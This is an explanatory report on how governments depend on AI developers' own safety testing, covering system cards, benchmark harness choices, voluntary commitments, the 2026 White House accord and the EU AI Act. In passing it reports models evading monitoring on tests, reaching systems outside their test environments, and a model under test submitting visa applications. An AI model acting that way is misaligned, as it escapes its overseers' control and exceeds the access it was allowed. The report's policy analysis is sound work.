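# How far governments rely on AI companies' own safety assessments and testimony

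## Why governments depend on what AI companies tell them

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the most capable AI systems. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers and their systems frontier models. These general-purpose models can write software, prove theorems and, more recently, find and exploit security holes. Governments want to know how dangerous a model is, ideally before its release, but they mostly cannot find out on their own. Officials read what the developer publishes, listen to its executives, and sometimes test the model on terms the developer has agreed to. Much of what they learn is therefore self-assessment, meaning the company's own judgement of how safe its model is, based on tests it chose and ran.

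Other regulators live with a version of this. A drug agency studies trial data that the manufacturer collected, and a bank supervisor starts from the bank's own books. But those supervisors have old powers to demand records, and standard formats in which to receive them. Frontier AI has much less of either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe outside access as mostly a matter of one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, with the developer able to influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes afterwards. (Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the answer.)

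### What a government needs to know, and who holds it

Buying a subscription to a new model and trying it out is not enough for an official to judge whether the model could help an attacker break into a hospital network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched its flagship model in September 2026, the version on sale refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate that a security hole works. With the safeguards off, the same model could run code of its choosing inside hardened web browsers through previously unknown security holes, according to expert assessments that OpenAI describes in the post. The official would therefore need access to the model without its safeguards, which only OpenAI can provide.

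Even access to the unguarded model is not enough for an outsider to judge its skill. A high test score can reflect skill or the presence of the answers in the training data, and an outsider needs the training records to tell which. OpenAI had this worry about its own results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but 39.0% on an in-house version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer set may be harder, but an official who had seen only the ExploitBench score would have formed a rather different picture of Astra's abilities.

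Brundage and colleagues give a longer list of what a serious outside check would require: the model's internals, its training process, how the company allocates its computing power, governance records, and interviews with staff. They include the last items because a model can do harm without reaching customers, for instance when the company uses it internally or a thief copies it. Public documents seldom give a test's exact conditions or reasons to think its result applies in other situations, and readers cannot tell from them whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

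Even if an agency received all of the companies' records, it might struggle to understand them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Researchers who stay in academia often borrow computing power from the companies, which affects what they choose to study. The article is an opinion piece, and neither figure directly measures government capacity, but they suggest why an agency might have this difficulty.

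### How the information arrives

The most systematic source is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its own test results and safety judgement. The company decides how much detail to include. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a complaint from two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, that Astra's card gives hardly any detail about an in-house test of how often the model makes things up, and omits even the number of test items.

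The card is usually based on a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating came with real restrictions on the product, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, decided that Astra had met it, and chose the restrictions.

Industry testimony is a looser category that covers everything companies and their trade associations tell policymakers in hearings, written comments, meetings and summits. It mixes facts about models with forecasts and warnings about what a rule would cost. Private briefings leave the least record. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks, many people saw the decision as responsible. Hatheway objected that the public's safety then depended on which executive happened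 to be in charge and whom that executive wished to brief.

### Using information, accepting conclusions, setting rules

Governments can rely on AI companies in three ways, which arguments about industry influence often conflate. A government can use information from a company, accept the company's conclusion about what that information means, or let the company set the rules for judging the matter. Each can happen without the others.

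Hatheway cites drug regulation as a field where society does not rely on companies to evaluate their own risks. This is only partly true, because manufacturers run the trials themselves. But the US Food and Drug Administration writes the framework for those trials and decides whether the drug goes on sale. When no law backs an AI developer's safety framework, the company provides the information, draws the conclusion and sets the rules.

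*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the first practice and drop the other two. California's governor asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the state's frontier AI bill, SB 1047. The report, whose motto is "trust but verify", proposes that companies publish information to standards written by policymakers, that the state draw on industry expertise, and that independent parties verify safety claims. It found a lack of transparency about how companies acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and about what happens downstream once people use the products.

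Dependence on companies to set the rules is easy to miss, because the test itself can look strong. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design a federal review of new models, possibly overseen by intelligence agencies. Hatheway objected that the companies under review would be helping to design the review. Under such a scheme, a government could run every test itself and still let the companies decide what counts as a pass.

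### The case for reliance and the case against it

Regulators know less than the companies do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites work on emerging technologies which holds that agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate them comprehensively, and so have to turn to industry experts. He adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's older argument that no central body can collect the knowledge good rules would need, because it is scattered, local and always changing. Dickinson does not conclude that governments should trust the companies. He expects large technology firms to shape any law written specially for them, and would rather leave most harms to the general law of torts, contract and fraud.

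Developers also keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The company is in a position to notice this first. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential.

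Perhaps the best argument for listening to developers is that some risks are visible only from inside the company. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's on tests that asked it to evade monitoring. Outside users do not see that reasoning in full, and the company had no obvious commercial reason to volunteer the finding. A government that dismissed all company information would have ignored this evidence.

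However, the companies that decide whether a system is safe are also competing to release it and have investors to satisfy. These pressures can affect an assessment even when everyone involved is honest. A team with a launch date has many reasonable tests to choose from, and may stop looking for problems sooner when the results are favorable.

Disclosure is selective too. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts got early access to the model and sceptics did not. He is a well-known sceptic himself, but OpenAI did choose who got early access. Published figures can also change. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, and an outside engineer told *Fortune*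 that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. TNW judged that most of the edits favoured OpenAI, though some favoured a competitor.

The cases for and against relying on AI companies conflict less than they seem to. A government can use a company's expertise, speed and inside knowledge and still check its conclusions, since the company has commercial interests and may disclose selectively. The conflict arises when outsiders cannot inspect the underlying material, because the government must then accept the company's conclusion or go without one. Access to that material is therefore a bigger issue than the company's honesty.

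### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human testers. The ARC Prize Foundation, an outside body, owns the benchmark and runs the official tests itself on games it does not release to the public.

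A language model needs a harness to play such a game. The harness is software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that the official harness had discarded the private reasoning of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to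 38.3%.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He ruled out harnesses built to beat the benchmark but allowed general settings open to all users, as long as the settings and cost were clearly reported, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

When Astra came out, the foundation ran it both ways and published the results the same day, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. Those two peaks come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The full set looks like this:

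| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Using the adapter, with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard score. The memory setup affected the score more than reasoning did.

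OpenAI's launch post listed 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures were accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the Standard harness, while Astra had run on OpenAI's harness with two settings changed, as a footnote disclosed. TNW, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a huge jump, but of 55 points rather than 92.

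The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are both valid, but they have different uses. An official who wants to compare companies or follow progress from year to year needs the Standard figure, 62.7%. One who wants to know what customers could get out of the system should look at the adapter figure, 99.9%, because the Standard figure would underestimate the model. A company wants a high score when it launches a product, but a low one when it has to show that its model falls below a danger threshold, and it could get that low score honestly by using a bare harness. Here an outside body owned the test, ran it both ways and published the full table. In a self-assessment, the company picks the set-up, and often nobody outside can try the other one.

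### Regulatory capture and information capture

Critics often call this dependence regulatory capture. In the classic statement of the idea, which Dickinson quotes, the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The usual explanation is that a favourable rule is worth a great deal to each firm but costs each citizen very little, so only the firms organise.

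Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too freely. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Evidence that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough to prove this. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

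They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. Their favourite cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it would eventually adopt the railways' view. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though generations of writers have cited it as proof that capture happened.

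The public interest is the hard part of this definition to identify. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could infer it from the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That helps less with AI, where much of the cooperation between government and developers rests on voluntary agreements. Under the definition, dependence on company information is also not in itself capture. An agency that relies on system cards because it has no other information may just be badly informed. Researchers have used interviews and studies of lobbying to try to determine whether AI policy meets the stricter test for capture.

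A second concept, information capture, fits the informational side better. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines it as control over a regulatory outcome gained through excessive information and the burden this places on everyone else. The paper studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules. The law requires the agency to consider everything it is sent and sets no limit on the amount. Well-funded companies send in technical comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions. Public interest groups run out of time, money or expertise and drop out. The agency ends up with submissions and threats to sue from only one side.

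Capture in Wagner's sense can occur even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anything. So an arrangement could meet her definition but not that of Carpenter and Moss, who require intent. She worried mainly about too much information, whereas AI companies are more often criticized for releasing too little. But she also saw secrecy as a problem, because it makes facts hard or impossible for outsiders to get. A long system card that omits the number of test items would have both problems.

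### Three questions for any arrangement

It may take years of evidence to establish whether a law or an agreement amounts to capture, but a reader can immediately ask three simpler questions about it: who makes the assessment, who can check it and with what access, and what happens if the assessment is false or the result is bad.

OpenAI assigned Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, drawing on its own tests and those of outside experts. People who could run the model without its safeguards did the checking, and everyone else has to rely on the system card. Under the framework itself, the rating leads to restrictions that OpenAI places on its own product and can relax. At launch, the company announced that it planned to loosen some of them within weeks.

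The puzzle-game benchmark is almost the opposite case. An independent body made the assessment and published its testing code, so the checking is unusually good, but a bad score has no consequence beyond embarrassment.

The federal review that the White House was considering in May 2026 would have improved on the first two answers by having government bodies oversee the review and giving them early access to the models. It was weak on the third because a model could fail the review and still go on sale. Hatheway concluded that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, however good the reviewers are.

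## Voluntary agreements and AI summits

Governments have obtained much of their information from AI companies through voluntary agreements, made first at the White House in 2023, then at a series of international summits, and again at the White House in September 2026. None of these agreements is legally binding. A government that cannot order a company to test a model can still ask it for a promise, and how much the company judges for itself then depends on how the promise is worded.

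### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) says that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them. The first promise was red-teaming, in which employees and outsiders would deliberately try to make a model cause harm. The tests would cover misuse, effects on society, and national security dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits.

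Accounts differ a little on who wrote the commitments. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) credited the administration with crafting them, but also praised the president for bringing the industry together to "hammer out" the steps. The Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) described the administration as a broker. Officials probably drafted the text and the companies negotiated over it.

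OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the clause that set the scope of the promises. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 or any other model then on the market. The clause also named nobody to decide whether a new model was "overall more powerful", which left the decision to the developer.

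In September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients convened eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The scope clause for this round, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's. The change made sense for firms behind the leaders because it covered their next improved model. Under the July wording, such a firm could have released better models for years without any of them being covered.

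In both rounds, the companies said they meant to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as still at an impasse.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first of the international AI summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union, but companies did not. The governments wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which developers should meet partly by testing.

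Six leading developers separately published descriptions of their safety policies at the British government's request. On the second day of the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened a smaller group of governments and companies, which agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. This was a step away from self-assessment, since officials would examine models themselves. But the agreement did not oblige companies to submit any particular model or give officials the power to delay a release.

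The British government sorted its published list of summit attendees into academia and civil society, governments, industry, and multilateral organisations. Because universities and campaigners share a category, the list doesn't clearly show how many attendees represented the public. Some independent groups did attend, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. But more than a hundred organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories were led by Britain's Trades Union Congress and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group.

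The British and South Korean governments announced the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, setting out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable.

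Seoul also added a commitment that the White House list had lacked. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. As written, this is a severe consequence, but each company would apply it to itself, much as OpenAI later did with Astra's cybersecurity rating. The commitments also asked each company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public took part in its assessments, so a company could have met that request by explaining that nobody outside took part.

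Still, a published framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and researchers have since scored companies against theirs.

### Paris and New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley did not have "safety" in their titles. France, with India as co-chair, called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The organisers wanted to discuss investment, public benefits and the environment as well as risk. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China. He announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and promised simpler rules.

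The guest list was also much wider than at Bletchley, with more than a thousand participants from government, business, research and civil society. This answered one of the complaints in the open letter, but it did little for outside checking because the summit's main text was a statement by governments on inclusive and sustainable AI that did not provide for any new testing of frontier models. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

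US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He also argued that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the summit was a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to the risks. At least one frontier developer therefore wanted a stronger safety agenda than the governments adopted, so the shift from safety to opportunity is hard to explain simply as governments doing what companies wanted. The industry certainly welcomed the investment, though.

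India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out the American delegation's aims. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the delegation, which included commerce and foreign affairs officials and joined heads of state, foreign ministers and business leaders. He said that developing countries were falling behind in using AI and should adopt it quickly in health care, education, energy, farming and public services. He rejected global governance of AI because he said bureaucracy and centralised control would hold adoption back.

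The delegation brought a programme to sell American AI abroad, under which American agencies would finance exports of the technology, send technical volunteers to help install it, and include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages on offer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, contributed a plan for standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The delegation presented common standards as a way to speed the adoption of American products, though they could also make agents safer. That aim gives the government an interest in the companies' success as well as in the safety of their products.

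### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

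They signed after a lunch that nearly two dozen technology executives attended, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also attended. Neither Eastland nor NPR mentions a guest from civil society or says who drafted the text. The text reads as a statement by the companies, with phrases such as "each of our companies".

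The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording. Each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
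2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking was clearly prompted by recent disclosures. Infosecurity Magazine points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment.

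The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord has no penalty, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certification, no technical standard for what an auditor must test and no list of auditors.

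All the reports in the 2026 accord's four layers go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the layers requires the company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. In 2023 the companies had at least promised public reports on their models. A company could comply fully with the accord, discover something alarming and fix it without officials ever learning of it. The accord also has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control.

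| Agreement | Who makes the assessment | Who can check it, and with what access | What follows if it is false or the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The company, with red-teamers from inside and outside | Outside red-teamers, and readers of what the company publishes | No penalty |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | The company, with governments taking part in some tests | Government testers, with the access the company agrees to give | No penalty and no power to stop a release |
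| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The company, against thresholds in its own framework | Outsiders whom the company chooses to involve, and readers of the framework | The company promises to hold back the model; no outside penalty |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No new assessment of frontier models | No new access | No penalty |
| US programme at New Delhi, 2026 | No assessment of frontier models; standards planned for agents | No new access | No penalty |
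| White House accord, 2026 | The company's internal controls and checking team | An external auditor or evaluator, with access left open | The board committee sees that the company fixes it; no outside penalty |

The 2026 accord adds a more formal check than the 2023 commitments had. An auditor can assess whether a company's whole system of testing and monitoring works, while outside red-teamers probe a model. But the phrase "operating as intended" limits what an audit can achieve, because the company decides what is intended, and an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed.

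### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. Duball reports his reason, which was that frontier models are very complex and it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who used the models for harm.

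Developers have technical knowledge that regulators lack, and National Law Review treats this as a reason for independent assessment. The same gap is usually cited as a reason to rely on the companies, but that conclusion does not follow. Detailed government rules could go out of date quickly, while a requirement to let a skilled outside inspector test a company's controls could survive changes in the technology.

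The accord was a concession by an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators. Eastland reports that officials were suspicious of the groups best placed to evaluate models because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". In June 2026 the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from official scrutiny and toward self-policing. Both descriptions are fair, because the administration had accepted that someone other than the developer should examine the models but left the developer to arrange it.

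Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies could "define what counts as safety". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) relays her comment from the BBC, along with a warning from Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne that self-regulation could produce only minimal safeguards. The accord's text mostly supports Weatherall's objection. It names the dangers that companies should monitor, so they are not entirely free to define safety, but it does not specify what level of danger is unacceptable.

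Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued in comments to NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm from developers' unsafe decisions, because the public bears that harm. If he is right, a better-drafted accord would not have helped much. Even when an auditor tells a developer's board that a control is failing, the board still has to weigh a delay against its rivals' next release.

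The companies defended the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not the only thing they would ever do, and wrote that it was significant that the leader of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit and review. He has a point about the number of labs involved, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, and the accord probably adds the most for signatories that had promised less. It changes little at the companies that were already doing these things.

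Huang said that there was no conflict between innovation and safety. That is harder to accept because, as Duball notes, *The New York Times* reported the same week, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing and that staff had raised security concerns months before a serious hacking incident. Amodei was more guarded, saying that the risks were very real and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

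The companies' plan to meet and write standards also poses an antitrust risk, according to Crowell & Moring, because competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The plan also lets the companies set the rules for their own controls, even if an outside auditor applies those rules honestly.

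### October to December 2026

Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, and none of them runs CAISI, where the government's own model testers work.

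The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, after consulting consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Civil society therefore has a formal role in the follow-up, though that role began after the companies had signed the text.

The first "action" came quickly. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported on 13 October that it was prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Two days later the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. It also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to an announcement cited by Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The council is to evaluate risks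 in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses); and the control and accountability of models. The study could give officials a view of the risks that does not come from a developer's system card, but it cannot replace testing a particular model.

On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six signatories and set dates for carrying out the accord. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

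Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting gave the agreement more weight. It did in that anyone can now see whether a company is late, but the agreement remains nonbinding. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work without knowing what counts as adequate.

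At the same meeting, task force members and the companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies were thus helping to reassure the public about discoveries made by their own industry.

The Reuters report named no auditor for any of the six companies. In *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* opinion piece with a headline about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) had already criticized the lack of rules about who may do the audits and raised the question of who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The question is still fair, since the accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining independence and lets each company choose its own.

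## Binding laws that rest on company self-assessment

A company that ignores the White House accord of 2026 faces no penalty. The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and China do carry penalties, but most of them leave the first judgement of a system's safety to the company that built it. To compare these laws, suppose a developer reports that its new model falls below the danger level for hacking, although one of its own tests put the model above that level. The laws differ considerably in how an official could discover the contrary result and what consequences the company would then face.

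### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, includes rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the company responsible for it (the "provider") must carry out a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

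In most cases the provider assesses itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for the systems in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Internal control involves no notified body, meaning an outside organisation that a government has approved to certify products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure in a few lines. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design process and plan for monitoring the product match that documentation.

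Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are subject to somewhat stricter rules. A provider that has fully applied the official European technical standards may still choose internal control. Otherwise, a notified body, which the provider can normally choose, must assess the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate goes through the procedures in those laws.

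The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on the work, so a shortage of qualified assessors could keep self-assessment in place even if it works badly.

Under this part of the Act, an official would most likely discover a false assessment after a complaint or an accident. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, points out that national market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation, evaluate the system and order corrections under Article 74. The provider will also have signed a legally binding declaration that the system conforms. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

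Nobody has tested any of this yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

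The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them itself. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's list of risks includes chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

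Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what result is acceptable. Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes its own safety framework, defines the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and tests its model against them. Companies made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. The main addition is that the developer must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model.

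Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges the maker of a very capable model to have outside experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The legal duty is looser than that. Article 55 requires an evaluation without requiring an outsider to perform it. The demand for independent external evaluators comes from the Code, in Appendix 3.5, and the Code excuses their absence in two situations:

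- The new model is "similarly safe or safer", with regard to the risk in question, than a suitable model that has already been assessed.
- The developer searched early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are practical, since good evaluators are scarce and repeating their work after every minor update would be wasteful. But the developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar enough and whether a candidate evaluator is qualified. In the hypothetical hacking case, a developer could rely on the first exception by comparing the new model with its predecessor on the same tests that missed the problem.

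### How the Commission could discover a false assessment

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on AI companies to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May, OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos had not produced an offer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, had already tested Mythos directly.

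The Commission's powers to compel providers took effect on 2 August. In the hypothetical case, it could proceed like this:

1. The AI Office notices something odd in the developer's report, or someone tells it. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool and can interview company staff during investigations. An employee who knew about the omitted test would be the most direct source.
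2. The Office demands the records under Article 91, for example the results of every hacking test on the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined under Article 101 for failing to respond as well as for incomplete or misleading answers.
3. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is in Article 92, whose wording Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Office can also use it to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.
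4. The testers run the model and compare their results with the company's.
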